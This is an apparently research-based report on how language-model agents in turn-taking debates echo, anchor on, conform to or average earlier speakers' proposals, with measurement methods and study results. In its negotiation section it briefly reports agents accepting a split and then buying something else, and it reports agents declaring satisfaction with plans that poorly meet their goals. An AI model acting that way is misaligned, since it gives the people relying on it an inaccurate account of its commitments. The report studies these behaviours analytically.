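# Conformity and repetition in turn-taking discussions among language-model agents

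## How language-model agents hold a discussion in turns

An agent is a language model that a program gives a role, instructions and a turn to speak in a discussion. Developers put several agents to work on one question, such as an exam problem, a moral dilemma or a travel plan, hoping that exchanging arguments will produce a better answer than one model gives alone. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, even when the agents are supposed to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies, of which 14 are from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in July 2025.

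In a turn-taking discussion, also called sequential or round-robin, the agents speak one after another and each sees what came before. Later speakers often repeat an earlier speaker's answer, sometimes in nearly the same words. This agreement is hard to interpret because the later agent may have changed its answer in response to what it read, or it might have given the same answer anyway. The second explanation is plausible because 81.5 per cent of the designs that Motger and colleagues coded included debates in which every agent ran on the same model.

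### One turn, step by step

Every turn repeats the same short loop. A program picks a speaker and assembles a prompt out of the instructions, the speaker's persona (a description of the character the agent plays and what that character prefers) and the transcript, which is the record of the earlier messages. The model writes a message. The program appends the message to the transcript, picks the next speaker and starts again. Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, a system in which agents plan a group trip, sets this out as an algorithm. With H for the transcript and p for the model that plays the participant, its core is:

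(action, message) = p(persona, H), then H ← H + (action, message)

The second half of that line matters most here, because it turns whatever one agent writes into input for all the others.

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's memory of the discussion consists of text that the program sends again. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation describes a separate session for each agent and an orchestrator that broadcasts every reply to all the other sessions before it chooses the next speaker. AG2, another widely used framework, describes the same cycle of selecting, speaking and broadcasting on its *GroupChat* manual page. ChatEval, an early debate system for evaluating text, simply pastes the earlier agents' messages into the next agent's chat history, according to *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025).

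Systems differ in what they include in an agent's prompt. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had GPT-4 agents bargain over a mug and take part in a bail hearing. Each agent received the scenario, its own private attributes (a buyer's budget, for example), the other agents' roles, the transcript and a running count of the statements left. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) limited their agents' memory to the messages of the last two turns. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, 86.1 per cent of designs pass messages on word for word and 10.6 per cent pass on a summary. When messages are passed on word for word, the next speaker's prompt contains the exact phrasing of an early proposal, which the speaker can copy.

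In this loop, only the first message of the discussion is written without seeing another agent's message. The second speaker has read one message, the third has read two, and by round two the first speaker has read everyone's. If three agents speak for four rounds, eleven of their twelve messages are written after reading a peer's. Some systems do not guarantee even one independent proposal. Kikuta's agents can question each other before proposing anything, so the first itinerary may already reflect the others' preferences.

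### Speaking in turn or all at once

Agents in a discussion can take turns, each replying to the latest message. In a simultaneous discussion, also called synchronous or parallel, a program instead sends the question to all agents at once and holds back the answers until every agent has finished. Manning and colleagues argue that turns are necessary because of how language models work, since one agent has to finish its text before the next can begin, but this applies only when an agent replies to the latest message.

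Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran synchronous and round-robin debates on the same 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask who was at fault in a quarrel. The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the synchronous format, each model gives its first verdict alone. If the verdicts differ, each model receives the other's verdict and explanation, and both answer again without seeing each other's new answer. In the round-robin format, each model sees the verdicts of the models that spoke before it in that round. Debates in both formats end when the models agree or after four rounds.

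Agents in a simultaneous discussion can't see each other's answers from the current round, so three agents give three independent opening answers, compared with one in a turn-taking discussion. From the second round on, every agent has read the earlier rounds, so the agents can influence each other between rounds, but their position within a round still has no effect. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues found in their 141 studies, 47.0 per cent were simultaneous, 42.4 per cent were sequential, and 8.0 per cent alternated between the two.

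### Who speaks next

The simplest speaking order is a fixed one. In ChatEval's one-by-one mode, Alice always speaks first, then Bob, then Carol. Because each agent always has the same position, an experimenter can't separate the effects of the two. If Alice's answer keeps winning, the cause may be her persona or the fact that she speaks first. First-speaker bias is the greater influence on the final result that comes from speaking first, with everything else held fixed. Only reruns with other agents in front can reveal it. A random order varies each agent's position over many runs. Manning and colleagues offer a random order in which no agent speaks twice in a row.

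In an invited order, the current speaker names the next. Kikuta provides this and a mode in which a facilitator takes an extra turn after every turn to choose the next speaker. The system also has two settings that affect how much each agent speaks. One makes every participant speak once per cycle, and the other lets a participant pass.

In moderator-chosen orders, a separate model reads the transcript and picks the next speaker. This is the default in AG2. In one protocol by Manning and colleagues, all agents write a reply, and a coordinator model reads the replies in private, adds one to the transcript and deletes the rest as if no agent had written them. *Shaping Opinion* (2026) replaces the moderator with a score that a small classifier computes for each agent, and bars the previous speaker from the next turn unless the last message explicitly addressed that agent.

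These flexible orders are closer to human conversation, but they make the effect of speaking position harder to study. An agent may get an early turn because its view suits the conversation so far, in which case researchers can't attribute the outcome to the early turn itself. The problem extends beyond moderated discussions, since Motger and colleagues found that studies of sequential debate seldom control or report the speaking order.

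### When the discussion stops and what counts as its answer

A program also needs a rule for ending the discussion. Manning and colleagues have a coordinator model read the transcript after each statement and decide whether to continue, with a limit of twenty statements. Other programs end the discussion when they detect a signal. Sample code from Microsoft closes a chat when the latest message comes from a designated approver and contains the word "approve", so "I cannot approve this" from the approver would also close it. Kikuta's trip planners stop once all participants in a row have said they are satisfied with the current itinerary. A new proposal or a pass resets the count.

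A discussion also needs a rule for choosing the final answer. In this report, consensus means that all agents give the same final answer, whether or not it is right. Kaesberg and colleagues use the word more loosely. Their consensus rules require agreement from more than half of the agents, more than 66 per cent of them, or all of them, and each agent indicates whether it agrees with the previous message. Their voting rules allow several solutions to remain until the agents vote. With Llama 3 8B agents on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, consensus rules reached a decision after 1.42 rounds on average and voting rules after 3.38. Most of that gap arose because the agents had to talk for three rounds before they could vote. When agents could approve as many solutions as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59 per cent of discussions ended without a winner.

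A judge is a separate agent that reads the discussion and selects or writes the final answer. The judge usually reads the same transcript as the debaters, so earlier speakers can still influence the decision. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared judges with voting and consensus. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, the agents decided jointly in 52.3 per cent of designs and a judge decided in 39.1 per cent. Among the 97 designs with a formal rule for combining answers, majority vote was the most common at 46.4 per cent, followed by consensus at 20.6 per cent.

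Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but open proposals need a further decision procedure. Kikuta's agents vote on whether each new itinerary should replace the current one. Under the "least misery" rule, for example, a new itinerary can replace the current one only if its lowest score from any participant is at least as high as the current one's lowest score. Participants can vote in parallel or in turn. When they vote in turn, each vote enters the transcript before the next participant votes, so the vote itself becomes a small turn-taking discussion.

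### One sentence, several causes

In an invented example, three agents have to agree on one plan for a Saturday. The first has a persona that likes museums, the second has a persona that likes hiking, and the third has a limit of 20 euros and must be home by six. The museum agent opens with a compromise proposal, which is one meant to be acceptable to participants who want different things. It suggests the city museum in the morning and a walk along the river in the afternoon. The hiking agent answers that the museum in the morning and the river walk in the afternoon would suit everyone. The budget agent writes the same sentence and adds that the museum is free on Saturdays and the walk ends at the station by five. In round two, the museum agent writes the sentence again, the others agree, and the program records a consensus.

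The hiking agent's reply is an example of echoing, which means restating an earlier speaker's proposal without changing its substance or adding a reason. A reader can see this in the transcript but cannot tell from it why the agent echoed. The budget agent's reply looks like reasoned agreement, because the agent checks the plan against a price and a deadline that the museum agent never mentioned. These reasons are useful, and a reader can look up whether the museum is free. But they may not have caused the agreement, since a model can write a justification for almost any plan in its prompt.

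An agent conforms when it moves towards other speakers' position because it has seen that position. Testing for this requires a no-peer control, a rerun in which the hiking agent speaks without seeing the other agents' messages. One rerun is not enough, because models normally choose their words with some randomness and the same prompt can produce different plans. Suppose the hiking agent picks the museum and the river in 30 of 100 reruns on its own, and in 80 of 100 after reading the museum agent's message. Reading the message then adds 50 percentage points, and the other 30 would have been there without it, although all 80 replies may look the same. Another rerun that shows the museum agent's plan without its arguments helps to tell whether the plan or the arguments made the difference.

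Anchoring occurs when an early proposal keeps later ones closer to it than they would be if made independently. An agent can be anchored even by a proposal it disagrees with. For example, the budget agent might reject the museum as too expensive and suggest the museum's free courtyard followed by the river walk, when on its own it would have suggested a picnic in the park. If the anchoring is strong enough, an agent trying to write a new plan ends up repeating the museum agent's sentence, and its reply reads as an echo.

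Inertia, an agent's tendency to repeat its own earlier answer, may fully explain the museum agent's sentence in round two, even though the words match those of the other two agents. A sample chat in Microsoft's documentation is similarly ambiguous. A reviewer agent suggests the slogan "Pure Power, Zero Impact", a copywriter agent adopts it word for word, and the reviewer then calls it excellent and approves it. The approval could reflect a fresh judgment or the reviewer's attachment to its own wording.

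Sachdeva and van Nuenen try to separate inertia from conformity statistically. Their model assigns each possible verdict v a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more probable:

score(v) = the model's general preference for v + the dilemma's tendency towards v + α · [1 if the model chose v in the previous round, otherwise 0] + γ₁ · (number of times v came up in earlier rounds) + γ₂ · (number of times v has come up so far in this round)

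Here α measures inertia, and the two γ terms measure conformity. In simultaneous debate γ₂ drops out, because no agent sees the others' verdicts from the current round. Every verdict in these debates came with an explanation, so the conformity estimate rises both when a model is persuaded by a good argument and when it merely follows the others.

### Asch's lines and the wheel of fortune

Two of these terms have a long history in the study of human judgment. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, placed a student in a group whose other members were all working for the experimenter. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line, and the real subject answered near the end. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 subjects accepted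 the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their judgments on those trials, though about a quarter of them never did.

The standard demonstration of anchoring involves no group discussion. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

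An agent that adopts the previous speaker's answer produces the same kind of data as Asch's conforming subjects, but the cause may differ. Asch could not tell from the answers alone why his subjects conformed, so he interviewed them afterwards and called what he learned "an indispensable source of evidence" (Asch, 1952). Some had come to believe that the majority was right, while others knew it was wrong but did not want to stand out. Psychologists later called these informational and normative conformity. Interviewing a model provides weaker evidence because the model's explanation is more text generated from the same transcript, and it need not match whatever determined the earlier answer.

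The situations also differ. Asch's subjects heard several people agree on a plain falsehood, whereas the hiking agent reads one proposal on a question with no correct answer. The number on the wheel was random and unrelated to Africa, but an earlier speaker's plan may contain a lot of useful information, so staying close to it can be sensible. A model may also repeat a plan because its training rewarded agreeable replies, or because words already in the prompt become more probable in the output. An experimenter has to change what the agent reads and hold the rest fixed to find out which of these causes the repetition.

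## What later speakers do with an earlier proposal

Before researchers can explain why agents repeat each other, they have to count how often it happens, which requires knowing what else a later speaker could have done. A later speaker can restate a proposal, accept it, amend it, average it with its own proposal, reject it or replace it. The table shows what each response might look like after the museum agent has proposed the museum in the morning and a river walk in the afternoon.

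| Response | Possible reply | What a coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | "The museum in the morning and the river in the afternoon would be nice." | The same plan with no new detail or reason |
| Accept | "Fine, count me in." | A commitment to the plan, and a later vote or action that fits it |
| Amend | "Yes, but let's skip the special exhibition." | A plan that keeps most parts and changes at least one |
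| Average | "You want three hours in the museum and I want one, so let's take two." | A figure between the two starting positions |
| Reject | "I don't want to spend a sunny morning indoors." | A refusal that offers no other plan |
| Replace | "Let's have a picnic in the park instead." | A plan that shares little or nothing with the earlier one |

### Coding a transcript

A single reply can fit several rows. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how norms emerge among agents, deals with this by coding agreement separately from the type of proposal. Under its codebook, "I agree with Agent 3 that we should contribute 5" counts as both agreement and a counterproposal if someone else has already proposed a different number. Coders also record whether each later speaker recommends more, less or the same as the first proposal in the discussion. This suits a study of anchoring, but it can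 miss when an agent repeats a later proposal. If the first agent proposes 10 and the next two propose 5, the third agent's proposal is coded as a decrease even though it repeats the second's.

Some programs automate part of the coding. In Kikuta's trip-planning system, agents choose actions such as "propose", "accept" and "reject", so the log shows who did what and no one has to interpret the messages. But the log records both amended itineraries and entirely new ones as proposals. To tell them apart, a coder has to compare the itineraries stop by stop, which is fairly easy because each one lists its destinations with arrival times, lengths of stay and costs.

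A coder should also record whose words an agent repeats, because an agent that repeats its own argument is showing inertia rather than echoing another agent. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) lists the moves agents make when they discuss how to label text. These include "redundant restatement", in which an agent repeats an earlier argument, and "stance maintenance", in which it reaffirms a viewpoint with phrases such as "I maintain that".

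When proposals are numbers, a researcher can measure averaging exactly. Suppose the earlier speaker proposed a, the later speaker would have chosen b on its own, and it now proposes x. The weight it gives to the earlier proposal is then

w = (x − b) / (a − b)

A weight of 0 means the later speaker kept its own figure, 1 means it adopted the earlier one, and 0.5 means it split the difference. The researcher needs to know b to use the formula, so the later speaker has to give a figure before it reads the transcript.

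Acceptance is harder to code because an agent can write that it agrees without changing what it prefers. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), a committee of five Qwen2.5-7B agents spends 20 rounds choosing between three ways of financing universal health care. With every message, each agent also writes down how strongly it prefers each option, so it is possible to check whether a change in the transcript later alters the committee's preferences or only its wording. But the program adds these preferences to the transcript, where the next agent can copy the numbers as easily as a sentence.

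### What similarity scores measure

Coding by hand takes time, so many researchers use a program to compare texts. ROUGE, a common family of scores, measures word overlap. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

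One agent might propose "museum in the morning and river walk in the afternoon", and another, after reading it, might propose "river walk in the morning and museum in the afternoon". All ten words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. Eight of the nine word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.89, and ROUGE-L is 0.7. The second agent has swapped the two activities, but its plan would look like an echo on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. An agent that wrote "exhibits first, then a stroll by the water after lunch" would have restated the first plan with hardly any word overlap.

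Embeddings handle paraphrases better. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two texts about the same subject are related in meaning even when they disagree, so they usually score higher than two texts on different subjects. For example, a message for the museum and a message against it both mention museums, mornings and Saturday.

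In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two Llama-3.2-3B agents debated 362 opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. One agent had the persona of an evidence-driven analyst, and the other had that of a values-focused ethicist. A third agent moderated neutrally, and nobody told the debaters to agree. The average similarity between the embeddings of their final stances was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that agents have a natural tendency to seek consensus.

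But one of Reza's case studies makes 0.880 hard to interpret. In a debate about whether film critics judge films by ideology, the agents' similarity fell from 0.793 in the first round to 0.770 in the last, which Reza describes as a breakdown in consensus-building. The average debate ended only 0.11 higher. Both agents also ran on the same model, so their stances might have been similar even if they had never read each other's messages.

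A rise in the agents' similarity during a debate is more informative than a high final score. When the agents discussed abolishing the US Transportation Security Administration, their similarity rose from 0.715 to 0.952 and then to 1.000. But agents can also become more similar without influencing each other. In a debate that started from a racist claim about Detroit, both agents had moved far from the claim by the end of the first round, and their similarity was already 0.859. They may have rejected the claim because of how their model was trained to respond to racism, regardless of what the other agent wrote.

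Reza's second experiment suggests that the baseline varies between setups. Two gpt-oss-20B agents with contrarian personas debated 100 topics for five rounds. Under a neutral moderator, many debates ended with similarities between 0.3 and 0.7. When Reza replaced the neutral moderator with one instructed to build consensus, most scores rose to between 0.8 and 0.95. Since Reza changed only the moderator, its messages probably caused the shift. But the debaters may have been following the moderator's requests for common ground without either adopting the other's proposal.

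A researcher can estimate the baseline by comparing agents from separate discussions of the same question. If the final stances of two such agents have a similarity of 0.80, and those of two agents in the same discussion have a similarity of 0.88, only the difference of 0.08 is specific to having talked to each other. This comparison needs no runs besides repeated discussions, but it is weaker than a no-peer control because the agents in separate discussions have also read messages from their own peers.

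### When the vocabulary narrows

*Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) tracked similarity across 7,500 discussions. Groups of two, three or five models read one of 500 online comments and tried to agree on a code, a short label for the comment's main idea. Each model first wrote a code alone. The models then took turns in a fixed order for one to five rounds, and each read one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns. The five-model groups consisted of Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral and Gemma.

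Word overlap generally rose with more discussion. With five models and a prompt that defined a code and asked for a concise one, the average final-round ROUGE-L score was 0.62 in one-round discussions and 0.71 in five-round discussions. But the prompt made a much larger difference. With a prompt to summarise the comment from the perspective of a social scientist, the score after one round was only 0.28. A request for a short label leaves models fewer words to choose from, so their labels overlap more whether or not they copy each other.

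Parfenova and colleagues also estimated the codes' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they vary. For each code, they found the two nearest neighbours among the embeddings and divided the distance to the second by the distance to the first. If the codes vary in d dimensions, the share of codes for which this ratio exceeds x is about x^−d. In two dimensions, a quarter of the codes have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, while in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does.

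In groups of three and five, the intrinsic dimension fell over the rounds, with the largest drop right after the models first saw each other's codes. In pairs, it stayed roughly the same. Average cosine similarity rose at first but dropped in the last round, ending only slightly higher than it began. Parfenova and colleagues interpret these results together as a compression of meaning that cosine similarity does not capture.

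The timing of the drop is consistent with models copying each other, but a model asked to refine its code might also produce a plainer, more typical one on its own. The same doubt applies to the study's measure of influence, which compares each model's output with what the other models wrote in the previous round. If Gemma's code resembles Llama's earlier code, Gemma may have adopted it, or both may have independently chosen the obvious label for the comment. Parfenova and colleagues measure self-repetition separately and find that four of the five models kept most of their earlier wording from round to round, while DeepSeek-R1 changed more of its wording.

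### Accepting and repeating in a negotiation

In a game with a known best solution, researchers can check whether agents were right to accept a proposal. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses a game in which two agents share a limited supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has a budget and three private projects that turn resources into points. One project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. A game has four rounds. The agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases independently. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent earns anything in that round.

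Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all six possible pairings. Yao and colleagues ran each setup in both speaking orders and used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw both agents' projects. A pair that missed the best allocation was therefore unlikely to have failed because a model couldn't do the calculation.

In games where the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated their exact joint allocation from the previous round in 46.5 per cent of rounds. This figure measures how often a pair repeated its own earlier decision, which is sensible if the decision was good, rather than how often one agent echoed the other. Pairs almost never repeated an allocation that had exceeded the supply (0.6 per cent). More worryingly, they repeated their allocation in 29.2 per cent of the 339 rounds in which their previous choice had stayed within the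 supply but could have earned more.

This is called stubborn anchoring. In half of the games, one agent's context was reset after every round and the agent was told that it was facing a new opponent. Stubborn repetition was 15.9 per cent in these games and 40.7 per cent in games with a stable partner, which suggests that having the earlier rounds in the prompt causes much of the repetition. The comparison can't show whether the agents were attached to their own earlier choices or to their partners', so it doesn't separate inertia from conformity.

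In the other comparison, Yao and colleagues showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before they started talking. Stubborn repetition rose from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent, which suggests that agents weren't sticking to poor allocations because they didn't know what their partner needed. The pairs earned more on average and exceeded the supply less often, but they found the best allocation about as rarely as before.

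Explicit proposals of what the other agent should take, along the lines of "you take four units of stone", appeared in 12.9 per cent of rounds. Agents usually made them in the very first message, before they had exchanged any information. In the first round of games with fixed projects, 20.4 per cent of these proposals led the partner to buy exactly what the proposer had suggested. Over all rounds, acceptance varied a lot by model:

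| Model | Share of proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that accepting so early leads to poor outcomes more often than not. Of the 20.4 per cent, 8.2 percentage points, or two in five accepted proposals, ended in a worse allocation than necessary, and the other 12.2 ended in the best one. Their figures support the conclusion for games in which the projects changed every round, where 20.9 per cent of proposals led to acceptance with a poor result and 14.4 per cent to acceptance with the best one. In games with fixed projects, good results were slightly more common.

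It is also unclear whether rejecting the proposals would have been better. Three in five of the accepted first-round proposals led to the best allocation, compared with an average of about 52 per cent of rounds across all pairings and scenarios in the study. However, agents may have accepted more often in easy scenarios, which would make accepting look better than it was. The counts may also be small, since the three first-round percentages fit counts as low as 4, 6 and 10 out of 49 proposals. The study shows that agents accept proposals before they can judge them, but it is uncertain how much this worsens the results.

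Agents also broke apparent agreements. In some rounds an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the proposer then bought something else. A language model labelled the transcripts and found abandoned agreements in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and in 41.7 per cent of the rounds where the pair exceeded the supply. Its labels only moderately matched human annotators' labels, so these rates are rough. Still, counting every "agreed" as an acceptance will overstate the number of acceptances.

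### Splitting the difference

When two agents want different quantities, they often settle in the middle. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated chain of three companies in which each agent negotiated the size of its next order with its supplier. The agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A forecasting tool or a standard formula first gave each agent a recommended quantity, and these two quantities set the limits of the negotiation. After three exchanges, the agents had to name a final quantity.

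Jannelli and colleagues report that when the prompt didn't specify a strategy, the agents mostly took the average, but occasionally settled on one of the two limits or failed to agree. They give no counts, so "mostly" could cover quite different rates. They also observed that the customer tended to be "stubborn" while the supplier was more "suggestible". Because the customer always spoke first, this difference could come from the agents' roles or from the speaking order.

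Matching answers are the weakest evidence of copying when the agents average their figures. The study's standard formula for order size is √(2 × demand × ordering cost ÷ holding cost). Both costs were set to 1, so the formula gives 4 for an agent with an average demand of 8 units and 6 for one with an average demand of 18. Once both agents know these two order sizes, each can work out that the midpoint is 5. If the customer says 5 and the supplier then says 5, the supplier may have copied the customer or done the same calculation.

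Meeting in the middle can also be a good decision. In supply chains, small changes in customer demand can cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. With either Gemini Pro or Gemini Flash, agents that shared information but did not negotiate scored 0.76 on the study's measure of these swings, where lower is better. When agents shared the same information and also negotiated, the score fell to 0.26 for Pro and 0.51 for Flash. In the cost experiments, negotiation roughly halved the total cost for Flash but raised it by about 15 per cent for Pro. These results come from a single pattern of customer demand. They also compare negotiation as a whole with no negotiation, so the averaging itself may not be the cause of the improvements.

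In the game by Yao and colleagues, meeting in the middle was often a bad choice because the agents' projects needed different things. Both agents asked for identical quantities of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds missed the best joint result. When Qwen and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects, equal splits with a poor result fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. Knowing more about the partner reduced these splits but increased stubborn repetition, which is a good reason to code the two separately.

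### Giving in, and proposing for someone else

With three participants, an agent can face two others who agree with each other. To study this, Kikuta generated 50 trip-planning meetings for each of three levels of conflict between the participants' preferences. The agents, all running on Qwen3.5-9B, spoke by invitation and decided on each new itinerary by majority vote. After each meeting, a language model rated from 1 to 10 how well the final itinerary met each participant's personal goals.

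| | Aligned preferences | Mixed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Average number of proposals | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Meetings that ended in consensus | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.93 | 8.39 | 7.13 |
| Participants with a score of 4 or lower | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

The agents made almost three times as many proposals when their preferences clashed as when they matched, so they weren't simply repeating the first itinerary. In 47 of the 50 conflicting meetings, every agent ended by declaring itself satisfied. But 17 of the 150 participants got an itinerary that scored 4 or lower, which a count of unanimous endings would not show.

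One of Kikuta's examples shows how this happens. Two participants repeatedly reject the proposals of a third, Elena. One of them, Jisoo, eventually urges Elena to wrap up the meeting, and Elena gives in. The final itinerary scores 3 out of 10 on Elena's goals. Every agent had explicit instructions to declare itself satisfied only if the itinerary met its most important goals, and not because others had done so or because the discussion was going in circles. Almost any coding scheme would count Elena's last message as an acceptance, and only the separate score shows that the plan suited Elena badly. That score comes from a model given Elena's goals and the itinerary, so it can't establish what the agent "really" thought during the meeting.

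In another meeting, the group rejects Noah's proposal twice. Leila then proposes an itinerary on Noah's behalf that includes what he wanted. A program that compares the two itineraries might count Leila's as an echo because they are so similar, but Leila has amended a failed plan so that others could accept it. A later speaker must read the earlier messages closely to respond this way. Such responses may help explain why, in a separate test of speaking order, later participants' proposals passed more often when preferences differed.

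Kikuta presents the two meetings as representative patterns but doesn't report how often each occurred. The prompt's instruction to put forward a concrete alternative instead of merely voicing a concern also pushed agents towards new proposals. With a different prompt, the same agents might have objected more and proposed less. The smallest model Kikuta tried, Qwen3.5-2B, sometimes repeated the same message or rejected proposals by referring to a "current route" that didn't exist, so some repetition is just a weak model malfunctioning.

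### Coding compromises in larger groups

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a scheme that identifies compromises directly to score text chats in which 391 groups of three people discussed a public policy. A message gets 0 if the speaker only defends a position, 1 if it seeks agreement by shifting to another or broader issue, and 2 if it looks for common ground on the policy itself.

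The scheme is difficult to apply, even with only three possible scores. Li and colleagues had Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the messages, and the two models agreed 90.0 per cent of the time. On a smaller sample of 89 messages, Gemma's score matched the consensus of three human raters only 51.7 per cent of the time, although the two never differed by more than one point. This sample was deliberately chosen to include messages of both low and high quality, which may have made exact matches rarer. Even so, agreement between two models is weak evidence that people would recognise the same messages as compromises.

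The scheme also gives a new compromise and a repeated one the same score, since both are attempts to find common ground. *Behavior is Not Enough* comes closer to measuring repetition, because its coders compare every later proposal with the first. But this comparison can show only that two proposals match. None of these studies uses groups of three or more agents to separate repetition of a compromise from agreement the same agents would have reached independently, so how often agents echo a compromise is unknown.

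Independent agreement may be especially common for compromises. If only a handful of plans suit all three of the museum, hiking and budget agents, for example, several agents may arrive at the same one as soon as they know what the others want.

That last condition complicates the test. Without reading the earlier messages, Leila could not have known what Noah wanted and would have been much less likely to propose the same itinerary. Someone comparing the two situations might conclude that Leila had conformed, when the difference came from having information about Noah. A fairer test of whether agents echo a compromise would tell each agent what the others want and remove only the compromise from the transcript.

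## Answering after others instead of at the same time

When agents answer simultaneously, the share of matching opening answers shows how often they agree independently. Running the same agents on the same questions in turns then shows whether they agree more or less often once the later speaker has read the earlier speaker's answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) made this comparison with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, the first version of their paper on moral dilemmas.

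### The dilemmas and the instructions

The dataset contained the 1,000 posts on which human commenters disagreed most, selected from 3,272 Reddit posts published between January and March 2025. The posts were recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. An agent could choose one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is at fault, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information.

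Each agent explained its verdict in at most two paragraphs, and from the second round on it had to respond to the other agent's points. The prompt told agents to make the correct verdict their top priority and not to switch to a wrong one just to reach consensus. The turn-taking prompt was nearly the same but also told each agent when it would speak. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran every pair of models in both formats. In the turn-taking format, they also ran all three models together and tried every speaking order.

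### GPT-4.1 in both formats

The simultaneous debates gave these results:

| Pair | Agreed in round one | No consensus after four rounds | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 66.1% | 9.4% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

The last column covers all 1,000 dilemmas, including those on which the pair agreed at once. GPT and Claude disagreed at first on 339 dilemmas. GPT changed its verdict in about 9 per cent of those and Claude in about 83 per cent. When paired with Gemini, GPT changed its verdict in only six of 464 disputed dilemmas.

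Because GPT rarely changed its verdict, the final verdicts in its debates mostly resembled its opening ones. GPT usually blamed the other party rather than the poster, in 79 per cent of dilemmas when it faced Claude and 85 per cent when it faced Gemini. Gemini switched from blaming the poster to blaming the other party in almost a third of the dilemmas it disputed with GPT.

The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When GPT and Claude disagreed at first but later reached consensus, the overlap between their values (the number they shared divided by the number either used) rose from 0.345 to 0.453. When they never agreed, the overlap rose only from 0.286 to 0.304. The larger rise could be a sign of persuasion, but it could also occur if one model merely followed the other's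 verdict and wrote an explanation to fit it.

In the turn-taking format, when Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66.1 per cent when the two answered independently. Assuming GPT still agreed wherever it would have agreed anyway, it adopted Claude's verdict in roughly seven in ten of the remaining dilemmas. In the simultaneous debates, where GPT read Claude's verdict after giving its own, it changed its verdict in fewer than one in ten. Gemini also followed when it spoke second, with about 90 per cent of those debates ending in the first round whether GPT or Claude had gone first.

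### Why Claude agreed less after reading GPT

When GPT spoke first and Claude second, about 40 per cent of debates ended in the first round. If Claude had ignored GPT's verdict, the figure should have been close to 66 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 1,000 dilemmas it would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points.

The instructions may have contributed. Gemini blamed the other party in 26 to 27 per cent of dilemmas when judging alone with a plain prompt, but in 51 to 52 per cent in the first round of simultaneous debates, before it had read any other verdicts. Claude's and GPT's verdicts changed much less between these two prompts. Still, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing how a prompt asks for a verdict flipped more verdicts than changing the dilemma itself. The turn-taking prompt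 could therefore have shifted Claude's or GPT's verdicts even though it differs little from the simultaneous one.

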